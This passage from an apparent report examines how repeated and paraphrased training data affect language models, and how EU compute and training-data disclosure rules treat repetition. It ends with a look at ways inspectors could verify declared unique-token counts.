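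Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. However, their tests used samples of 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20-trillion-token collection, so a page with 100 copies in the full collection would appear only about twice in an average sample. A model trained on the full collection would encounter every copy, and the tests do not show that it could do so without loss. The experiments therefore compare the quality of the selected pages more than the effect of repeating them.

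Some developers now use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the method to many languages, reports that the benefit of deduplication varied widely between languages. Restoring some copies based on cluster size, a step called rehydration, helped even where deduplication had made little difference. The Portuguese collection in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) also gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight of very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate.

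*Olmo 3* describes a different approach to the same problem. Its developers first removed duplicates of every kind, which discarded the information about how many copies each document had, and later repeated documents that a classifier rated highly. A dataset with few unique tokens can therefore be more carefully selected than one with many, which may include a great deal of poor text.

### Different words, same meaning

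All the rules so far compare wording, so a document and its translation both count as unique. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on them also changes a model in different ways. For each of 1,000 documents, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on the document would change the model's parameters. They compared it with the gradients for altered versions of the document, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and for unrelated documents.

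In small models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language and capital letters, so the gradients of a document and its translation could be no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were much more similar. The same data set may therefore contain fewer distinct lessons for a large model than for a small one.

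Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective number of documents. If a model trains on n documents drawn evenly from K distinct meanings, they are worth about

n / (1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. The value of ρ runs from 0, when the model treats different wordings of a meaning as unrelated, to 1, when it treats them as the same. As n grows, the total levels off at K/ρ. A rise in ρ therefore lowers the amount of distinct text available to the model, even though the number of unique tokens on a declaration would stay the same.

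Larger collections also contain more close matches in meaning. The researchers turned about 190 million documents from deduplicated FineWeb-Edu into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. This distance shrank at a steady rate as samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million. In a collection of entirely synthetic text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

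The evidence that such matches harm training is indirect. The largest model in the training test had only 344 million parameters, too few to recognise shared meaning reliably, so Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies as a stand-in. They drew the training documents from pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents. Small models did about as well with a small pool as with a large one, but larger models did increasingly worse with a small pool. Exact copies are a worst case, because a translation or a second account of the same event usually adds something new. A few texts with the same meaning should do no more harm than a few exact repeats, which did little harm in the experiments on whole data sets.

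### Is a paraphrase new data?

A developer who runs short of text can have a language model paraphrase existing documents. MinHash will usually count a thorough paraphrase as new, although its facts come from a document already in the training set. Qin and colleagues call both repeats and paraphrases "derived tokens" and measure how much fresh text each can replace.

They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions, a list of frequently asked questions or a table. They then trained their small models on both the originals and the paraphrases. For each method, they estimated the most that derived tokens could add, however many the developer used. The table gives this maximum as a multiple of the original data, calculated from their fitted constants for 20 unique tokens per parameter.

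| Model size | Maximum from repeats | Maximum from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million parameters | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrases were clearly better than repeats for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. They did relatively better when there was less original text per parameter. At 600 million parameters, paraphrases had no clear advantage even with very little text, and repeats were better above about eight unique tokens per parameter.

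The faster decline for paraphrases fits the idea that larger models recognise shared meaning, but that idea does not explain why a paraphrase should be worth less than an exact copy. One possible reason is that the small rewriting model lost details or introduced errors. Its paraphrases may also have carried knowledge from its own training, which would help a tiny model more than one closer to the rewriter's size. A better rewriting model might therefore change the result, so the figure for 7 billion parameters is weak evidence that all synthetic text is worthless.

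Other studies found larger benefits. Qin and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2024), who made pretraining about three times as fast by using rephrased web pages, and Kang and colleagues (2025), who reported a five- to tenfold speed-up when about 30% of the training data was rephrased. The distillation experiments by Kim and colleagues showed that generated text can help a model even when all the information in that text comes from the original data.

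Paraphrases therefore fit neither category well. Counting them as unique could greatly overstate the supply of new information, while counting them as repeats could understate what the model learned. *Nemotron-CC* lists synthetic tokens separately, with 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text and 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses a measure much like effective data, counted in tokens of human-written text.

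As with distillation, the compute total depends on whether the developer includes the operations used to generate text. Qin and colleagues exclude the operations used to write the paraphrases from their training compute. Generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations, and training a 600-million-parameter model on that token takes about 3.6 billion. For the paraphrased part of the data, a total that covers only the training run therefore omits nearly half of the operations.

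## What do developers and official forms report about repetition?

An outsider needs both the number of unique tokens and the number of tokens seen in training to correct a compute figure for repetition. Developers once published enough detail to work out both. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, lists the size of each data source and the number of epochs over it.

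| Source | Tokens in the data set | Share of training tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The sources add up to 499 billion tokens, which is also the total in *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a guide to recording the size of training data. The model trained on only 300 billion tokens, covering less than half of the Common Crawl text but going through Wikipedia more than three times. By the figures in the table, about 238 billion of those tokens were unique, so roughly a fifth were repeats. Dividing 300 billion by 499 billion gives an average of 0.6 epochs, which would suggest no repetition.

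The choice of token count also affects compute estimates. The formula 6ND gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the 300 billion tokens seen. Using the size of the data set instead gives 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about two thirds too high.

The developers of Galactica gave one figure, 4.25 epochs, for the whole training set. That is enough only when a developer repeats everything equally.

Meta's reports on its Llama models became less detailed over time. *LLaMA* (2023) gives the number of epochs for each of seven sources, from 0.64 for code to 2.45 for Wikipedia. *Llama 2* (2023) gives a total of 2 trillion tokens and mentions that the developers sampled factual sources more heavily, but not by how much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a total of 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model and the shares of four broad kinds of text, but no epoch counts.

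### Recent open models

Some developers of open models still report both unique and total training tokens. Meta's *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes small reasoning models trained on 4.2 trillion tokens drawn from about 2 trillion unique tokens of public data, an average of about two epochs. The paper compares the 4.2 trillion with the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both totals include any repeats. Qwen3's technical report does not give the number of unique tokens, so the ratio between the two models' unique tokens is unknown.

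The developers of Olmo 3 released the training data itself. They built a training mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion, and repeated highly rated documents in the mixture before training began. A developer who uses this method can truthfully report a single epoch over the mixture, even though the model trains on some documents several times. Anyone can count the copies in Olmo 3's data, but for most models outsiders have only the developer's description.

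Paraphrasing makes the total even harder to interpret. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tested it as an alternative to repetition. Training for ten epochs on the original text gave 23.8% correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ten epochs on one paraphrase gave 27.4%, and one epoch on ten different paraphrases gave 28.9%. The company then used paraphrased text in training the model and reports a total of 15.5 trillion training tokens. Most matching rules would count the paraphrases in that total as unique.

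### Is a shortage of text forcing developers to repeat?

*Will we run out of data?* (2022) compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount that developers use to train language models. Its 2024 revision projects that training sets will reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. After that, developers who wanted larger training runs would have to repeat text, generate it or find private sources.

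The published epoch counts show a narrower shortage, limited to particular kinds of text. The GPT-3 and LLaMA developers repeated Wikipedia and some books while leaving part of their other text unused. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of only openly licensed and public-domain text, where good sources ran short much sooner. Its developers repeated many of the best sources six times in a run of one trillion tokens. These repetition counts are mostly within the range where repeated text keeps much of its value.

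The leading companies have not disclosed whether they repeat more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training compute and method of building the data set, citing competition and safety. Companies with large budgets have the strongest reason to repeat text, because their compute can grow faster than the supply of good text. But they can also afford to license private data and generate synthetic text, so their budgets alone do not show how much they repeat.

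### The EU's compute guidelines

The European Union has the most detailed official rules on reporting training data and compute. They appear in three documents from July 2025, which were written for different purposes and do not share a definition of a token count.

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission estimates training compute with the standard formula C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the total number of training tokens. A worked example shows that D includes repeated tokens, although the wording alone could also mean unique tokens. In the example, a language model identified only as Model G has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The Commission counts this as about 10 trillion training tokens and arrives at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

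If D were 61 billion, the formula would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The difference matters legally because the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Without repeats, Model G's compute is less than 1% of that threshold. Counting repeats puts it above the threshold, although its effective compute is far below the declared total.

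The guidelines contain calculations for eight models but give an epoch count only for Model G. For five others, the Commission multiplies the number of parameters by a single token total, which ranges from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion. Some of these totals may include repeated tokens, but the Commission did not need to find out because the compute estimate would be the same whether or not they did.

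The calculation for the other two models doesn't use a token count. Providers, the companies that place models on the EU market, may multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use (utilisation). Model H, with 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

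A compute figure based on hardware is poor evidence of how much text a model processed. Dividing Model H's figure by 6N gives about 108 trillion tokens seen, three times the largest total for any other model in the guidelines. The real number was probably much lower, because the chips may have run well below 50% of their peak speed or the reported hours may have included work other than ordinary training.

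Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. A few extra passes over a small source could fall within that margin, but a change from one epoch to four over the whole data set would not.

The guidelines also partly settle whether to count compute spent on generating text. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the provider later discarded. It need not include compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a larger model from which the new one was distilled.

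In the distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues, the total could therefore exclude the eight teachers' training, but would include the compute used to generate their text if that text remained private. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so neither training the teachers nor generating their text counts towards the student's total. Two models with the same official compute may therefore differ in how much generated text they were trained on and in how often their training repeated human text.

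### The public summary of training data

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must also publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and it covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

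For text, providers choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They can give an approximate size in another unit instead. According to the European Commission, this part of the form describes the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". The most natural reading is that the data set is counted once, so a provider that trained on the whole set several times would not report the later passes.

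The instructions do not mention epochs, so two developers could follow them in good faith and report different sizes for the same training text. One might store a document once and have the training program load it four times. Another might write four copies into the training file while preparing the mixture. Both models would train on the same text, but only the second developer's file would contain the repeats after pre-processing and before training.

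The Commission does not require providers to report the exact mixture of sources, in order to protect trade secrets about how they select data and train models. For synthetic data, providers must describe the models that generated it but need not report the number of tokens. They may add optional details, such as how they split text into tokens for the size estimate. They could also include their epoch counts and deduplication method there, but these are not required.

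Answers to the size question have revealed little in the summaries published so far. In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared summaries for 11 models. Six were in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, as well as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. In the middle band, the developer Bria gave a more precise figure, "up to 19.2 billion tokens".

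SmolLM3-3B's band may also depend on whether repeated tokens count. Hugging Face, the model's developer, reports 11.2 trillion training tokens, which falls in the top band if repeats count. If only unique tokens count, and more than about a tenth of the total were repeats, the model would fall in the middle band.

The summaries also take some work to find. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act* that there is no single registry and that each provider publishes its own summary in its own format. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, providers must use the template, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that fail to publish a summary. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

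### The confidential documentation form

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can get more precise figures than the public can. The AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation, including the number of data points used in training. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, sets out how providers that follow the code should record this information. The AI Office can request this information, but it must state its purpose and ask only for the items it needs.

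The precision depends on who receives the information.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Description of training | Included | Included | Not included |

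Providers must define the unit of their data points, such as tokens, documents or images. They do not have to state whether they counted each token once or every time the model processed it. A provider could therefore enter unique tokens, tokens seen or the size of a mixture that already contains repeats.

Epochs appear only in sample text for the description of training. The sample describes a model trained for one epoch on its pretraining data and ten on a set of human preferences. A provider that followed the sample would report the two stages separately, which is useful because repetition has different effects in fine-tuning than in pretraining. But a general description without epoch counts would also meet the instructions.

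Deduplication has no separate field either. Providers describe how they processed their data, with filtering, tokenising and augmentation given as examples. They may mention deduplication there, but they need not state how they matched duplicates or how much text they removed. Even figures labelled "unique tokens" would therefore be hard to compare between providers.

### How Model G could appear in each document

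If Model G's provider completed all three documents, it could give these figures for the same training run.

| Document | If repeats count | If each token counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Compute guidelines | About 10 trillion tokens | Not allowed |
| Public summary | More than 10 trillion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Documentation form | 1.0 × 10^13 tokens | 6.1 × 10^10 tokens |

61 billion times 164 is exactly 10.004 trillion, so counting repeats would barely put the model in the top band of the public summary. A provider could use 10 trillion tokens to calculate compute and report 61 billion as its training data without making a false statement. A reader who saw both numbers but no epoch count might suspect an error or an attempt to deceive.

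The AI Office might be able to resolve the difference using the other fields. Dividing the compute by 6N gives an estimate of the tokens seen, and dividing that by the reported data points gives a rough epoch count:

R ≈ C/(6·N·U)

For Model G, with 61 billion data points, the calculation gives about 158 epochs, close to the true 164. If the provider reported 10 trillion data points instead, the same calculation would give about one epoch despite the repetition. A result near one can therefore mean either that the provider used each token once or that it included repeats in its count.

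The estimate of 158 epochs is also imprecise. The allowed 30% error in compute alone would widen it to a range of about 110 to 205. Compute spent generating synthetic data would inflate the estimate, because it adds operations without adding passes over the text.

The parameter count causes a larger problem for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The compute formula uses the smaller number, but the documentation form requires the total. Using the total would make the estimate of tokens seen about 18 times too low, so a model trained for 18 epochs could appear to have made a single pass over its data.

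### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The three EU documents are recent enough that a revision could easily have changed these definitions. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion as the 2025 text of the guidelines on general-purpose models. However, it dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, which gives the impression that they were revised.

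The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, and the Commission was still offering the same documents there in late August 2026. The law firm's dates are therefore probably mistakes. The French edition of the template, the Commission's *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public* (2025), also still had its original date of 24 July 2025 then.

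California's AB 2013, a training-data transparency law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the number of data points in their data sets, but it allows broad ranges and does not require them to report epochs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the safety of the most advanced models, do not require token counts.

### Public databases

Researchers who compare many models usually rely on databases instead of official forms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks more than 3,700 AI models, treats the size of the data and the number of passes as separate quantities. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates compute as

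C = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

In this formula, the number of training examples must exclude later passes, or the repeats would be counted twice. Model G's entry would need 61 billion tokens and 164 epochs. Entering 10 trillion tokens, the total across all epochs, along with 164 epochs would overstate the compute 164-fold.

Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, defines training data size in *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) as the number of distinct data points, "counted only once regardless of how many times they're seen". Using this number as the D in 6ND would underestimate the compute of any model trained for several epochs.

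Such definitions are useful only to the extent that developers publish the information needed to apply them. Epoch AI has an epoch count for 809 of 3,731 models, or 22%, compared with 38% for training compute and 64% for parameters. Someone who knows only a model's training compute therefore often cannot look up how many passes over the data it covers. If the count is missing, the developer may have trained for one epoch or may have repeated data without reporting it.

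Training data can include repeated tokens even when a model is recorded as trained for one epoch. Epoch AI lists Llama 2 70B as trained for one epoch on 2 trillion tokens, although Meta sampled factual sources more heavily. If that meant using some documents more than once, the number of unique tokens is below 2 trillion. Epoch AI calculates the training compute as 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the token count and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware. These estimates agree closely, but they would be the same whether or not any tokens were repeated.

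Sources can also differ in whether they count words or tokens. The guide that gives GPT-3's total as 499 billion tokens converts this to 374 billion words, at 0.75 words per token. Our World in Data's chart gives its unit for language as words, but the accompanying explanation refers to tokens. For English text, confusing the two causes an error of about a quarter to a third, similar to the error allowed in EU compute estimates.

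## How far can a compute figure mislead if repetition is not declared?

Suppose a developer declares 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a language model with 400 billion parameters. This is almost ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the model processed about 40 trillion tokens during training. The declared compute would be the same whether these were 40 trillion different tokens or 1 trillion tokens used 40 times each.

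### Four runs behind one declaration

The effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, with its constant R* rounded to 15, gives an estimate of the difference. Under this law, 16 epochs over 2.5 trillion tokens are equivalent to 26.2 trillion fresh tokens. Multiplying that by 6N gives an effective compute of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Epochs | Unique tokens (trillions) | Effective data (trillions) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Effective compute if surplus parameters also lose value (FLOP) |
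|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 10 | 37.2 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 40 | 1 | 14.9 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The last column comes from the full law, which also discounts parameters beyond about one for every 20 unique tokens. Ten trillion unique tokens are enough for 510 billion parameters, so the law discounts none of the four-epoch model's parameters. One trillion unique tokens are enough for only 51 billion, and the full law predicts the same loss as a single pass over 8.2 trillion unique tokens.

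The discount on surplus parameters is doubtful, because it almost disappeared when Lovelace and colleagues corrected the law's base formula. Their correction also raised R* to 38.7, which would put the 40-epoch run at 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Their own training runs gave an R* of 7.8, which would put that run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For the four-epoch run, the same two values give 9.3 × 10^25 and 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice of fit therefore makes little difference at four epochs but changes the estimate about threefold at 40 epochs.

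### Why a penalty law gives a much worse result

Chai and Xiong estimate the excess loss over a run on fresh text, using z, the number of extra epochs multiplied by the parameters per unique token. The table applies their formula to the same four runs. For comparison, the last column gives the excess loss if the model learned nothing after the first pass. That column uses the corrected Chinchilla formula and assumes four bytes per token.

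| Epochs | z | Excess loss by Chai and Xiong's formula (bits per byte) | Excess loss if repeats taught nothing (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 15.6 | 0.38 | 0.023 |

An excess of 0.38 bits per byte is very large. When Chai and Xiong trained models for one pass over the same billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.15 lower than a 14-million-parameter model's.

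The two methods diverge because under an effective-data law, repeats can be worthless but never harmful. The last column therefore shows the most that repetition can add to the loss under such a law, leaving aside surplus parameters. Chai and Xiong's formula has no such limit, and at 16 and 40 epochs it predicts a model worse than one trained for a single epoch. This does happen in small models. In their main experiments, they could compare 15 runs with z above 11.3 with a single epoch on the same text, and all 15 ended up worse. However, those runs had at most 20 training tokens per parameter, and the invented model has 100.

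Converting these penalties into effective compute gives implausible results. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the 16-epoch model would be only as good as one trained for one epoch on 160 billion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the declared total. This happens because the formula's data term is already down to about 0.008 bits per byte at 40 trillion tokens, so even a small penalty translates into a huge apparent loss of data.

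The result also depends heavily on the penalty coefficient. The 2023 runs, which included models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, gave a coefficient about a twentieth as large. With that value, effective compute is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 epochs and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40. The 16-epoch estimate is then fairly close to those from the effective-data law, but the 40-epoch estimate is still far lower.

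### How far the formulas are stretched

Both methods extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them. The invented run uses about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest run by Muennighoff and colleagues, and about 400,000 times as much as the largest run behind Chai and Xiong's formula. The model in that last run had 361 million parameters.

The effect of model size is especially uncertain. In Chai and Xiong's main experiments, the penalty depended on size only through z. In a separate set of runs on mixed text, it was also inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.46. If that trend continued from 361 million to 400 billion parameters, the penalty would be about 25 times smaller than the formula predicts. But Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of unique text harmed larger models more, even with strong weight decay.

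Chai and Xiong also show how such formulas can fail outside the range they were fitted to. They fitted a more complex formula to models of up to 511 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of models with 1 and 2 billion parameters fairly well. But for data sets 5 to 20 times smaller than those in the fit, it predicted that 12 epochs would be better than one, whereas 12 epochs were worse in all four cases they tested.

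The benchmark scores from 2023 provide a check that does not depend on extrapolating a loss formula. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 14 epochs had a z of about 9, between the values for the invented run at 16 and 40 epochs. On the language tasks, it scored about the same as the 4.2-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch, which used less than a quarter of the compute. The effective-data law, without the discount on surplus parameters, would put the larger model's effective compute at about 70% of its actual compute. The comparison is noisy, but it suggests that the law may understate how much repetition harms task performance.

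### Model G

Model G, the European Commission's example of a model trained for 164 epochs, is small enough that its parameter count is within the range of the 2023 experiments. Its 61 billion unique tokens are enough for about 3.1 billion parameters under the full law, and it has only 2.6 billion, so there is no surplus to discount. After 164 epochs the effective data has reached its ceiling:

D′ ≈ 61 billion × (1 + 15) ≈ 976 billion tokens

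Model G's effective compute is therefore about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the declared 1.5 × 10^23. Only the declared figure exceeds the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. Even the fit in which repeats lose only 1% of their value per pass gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, still below the threshold. By Chai and Xiong's formula, Model G would be worse than a model trained on the same text only once, but Model G's 164 epochs are ten times the most in any run the formula is based on.

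The tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a much smaller gap in predicted loss. The effective-data law predicts a loss of 2.20 for Model G and 2.16 for a model of the same size trained on 10 trillion fresh tokens. Once a small model has been trained on trillions of tokens, more text helps little because most of the avoidable loss is then due to the model's size.

The discrepancy does not by itself change Model G's legal position, because compute spent on repeated tokens counts towards the 10^23 threshold. But the European Commission describes that threshold as the compute typically used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Model F, another example in its guidelines, has 2.5 billion parameters and processed 12 trillion tokens. If all those tokens were unique, Model F was trained on almost 200 times as much unique text as Model G, yet its declared compute is only about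 20% higher.

As an exception, the guidelines do not treat a model above the threshold as general-purpose if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and they do treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it can. Model G's provider could therefore argue that heavy repetition had left the model too weak to count as general-purpose. The provider would need evidence of what the model can do, but an epoch count would at least explain why the model was less capable than its compute suggested.

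### Comparison with the 30% margin

The EU allows compute figures a 30% margin for mistakes in counting operations. A provider that counts every repeat correctly makes no such mistake, but the margin is still a useful guide to how much imprecision regulators already accept.

Under the effective-data law, the invented run's effective compute is 7% below the declared figure at four epochs, 34% below at 16 and 63% below at 40. Including the discount on surplus parameters widens the gap to 46% at 16 epochs and 79% at 40. The gap reaches 30% at about 14 epochs without this discount, or about 11 with it.

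Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that it could do so earlier. For a model with 100 training tokens per parameter, they find that the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one at about eight epochs. Eight passes over 5 trillion tokens would then be worth 22.5 trillion fresh tokens, or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 44% below the declared figure. At four epochs, the excess loss from their formula is no larger than the usual difference between runs with different random seeds. Failing to declare four epochs would therefore do little harm, but failing to declare more than 16 could cause a larger error than the EU accepts in the compute figure itself.

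Counting errors can make a provider's compute estimate too high or too low, so they partly cancel out when a regulator compares many models. Ignoring repetition in pretraining makes a model look better trained than it is, so these errors add up. For Model G, a figure 30% below the declared total would still be just above the EU's 10^23 threshold, whereas the discount for repetition puts the figure well below it.

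### Correcting too much

An analyst who suspects repetition can make the opposite error. If the analyst assumed 40 epochs but the hypothetical model had trained on only fresh text, the analyst would credit it with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and underrate its training by a factor of 2.7.

Knowing the epoch count would not be enough, because some training methods make much better use of repeated data than others. For masked diffusion models, Prabhudesai and colleagues found an R* of about 513. At that value, the invented run keeps 96% of its declared compute even at 40 epochs, and Model G comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, back above the EU threshold. Both estimates are relative to diffusion training on fresh text. The Commission does not describe how the developer trained Model G, so an outsider cannot tell which constant applies.

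Ordinary next-token models can also do much better than the standard discount implies. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens. Its loss was 3.88 with standard weight decay and a tuned number of epochs, and 3.42 after they also tuned the weight decay and learning rate. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that achieving the same improvement with more data would take about 2.7 times as much fresh text, though the formula comes from different text and is only a rough guide here. In the invented run, 40 epochs reduced effective compute by the same factor.

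Strong weight decay also lowered the loss of a diffusion model of the same size, but only from 3.60 to 3.48. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak regularisation of next-token models explains most of the advantage that earlier studies found for diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Its next-token models matched or beat diffusion models on repeated data when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. A rival would therefore not need an unusual kind of model to get more from repeated text than the standard discount assumes.

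Results on repeated data vary for next-token models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compares runs that each processed 96 billion tokens, of which 0.5 billion to 96 billion were unique. Repeating 10 billion tokens about ten times did only mild harm to next-token models, so a fixed limit of four epochs would have been too strict.

### Comparison with yearly gains in efficiency

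Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because their algorithms and data improve. An outsider who compares an old model with a new one on compute alone therefore misjudges their relative ability, even if neither was trained on repeated text.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six times, with results ranging from no gain to 50 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. That estimate also covers training after the main run.

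Most such estimates compare published models, whose training compute is often uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* instead reports a controlled experiment. The researchers trained small models using public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. The researchers expect faster growth at the frontier, partly because some improvements help only in larger runs.

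The table shows how long progress at three of these rates would take to produce a change as large as the error from ignoring repetition.

| Run | Declared compute divided by effective compute | At 1.57 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, 4 epochs | 1.1 | 2 months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks or less |
| Invented model, 16 epochs | 1.5 | 11 months | 3 months | 2 months |
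| Invented model, 40 epochs | 2.7 | 26 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Model G, 164 epochs | 10 | 5 years | 16 months | 12 months |

At the faster rates of progress, ignoring a one-year difference in release date would mislead an outsider more than ignoring 40 epochs. But release dates are usually public, so the outsider can allow for average progress, but cannot correct for repetition if the epoch count is undeclared. The comparison is approximate because the yearly gains are based on benchmark scores, while the table's discounts for repetition are based on predicted loss.

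Repetition and data quality may also be linked. In the controlled experiment, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the whole period and better models raised it 3.7-fold. Much of the data improvement came from stricter filtering, which leaves fewer unique tokens and can force a developer with a large compute budget to repeat them. A high epoch count may therefore accompany unusually good text. An outsider who discounted the repeats without allowing for that quality would underrate the model.

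## Can an outsider check a declared number of unique tokens?

Inspectors can verify a compute total without learning anything about repetition. One way is to work from the hardware used. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so 10,000 of them can do no more than 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the developer of the invented 400-billion-parameter model had only those chips for that long, the declared 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be impossible. The other way is to calculate the total with the formula 6ND. Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether the two totals agree, and also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

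An inspector who trusts the total compute C and knows the parameter count N can divide C by 6N to get the number of tokens seen in training, here 40 trillion, but cannot tell how many of them were unique. To check the unique count, the inspector needs a record of the training data and a reason to believe that record.

### Sealing the record and replaying parts of it

A developer can give an outsider cryptographic hashes of the documents in its record. Nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so the developer cannot swap the documents later. The record may still have been false when the developer made the hashes.

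Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tying the training record to the chips. Each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its settings, data in training order and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each saved hash. They would then restart training from one checkpoint with the recorded data, on a cluster both sides trust, and check whether they reach the next checkpoint. The same cluster could count the distinct documents in the transcript without showing the inspectors any text.

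Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But Shavit's proposal has several unsolved problems, and nobody has tested it as a whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging parameters on chips as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

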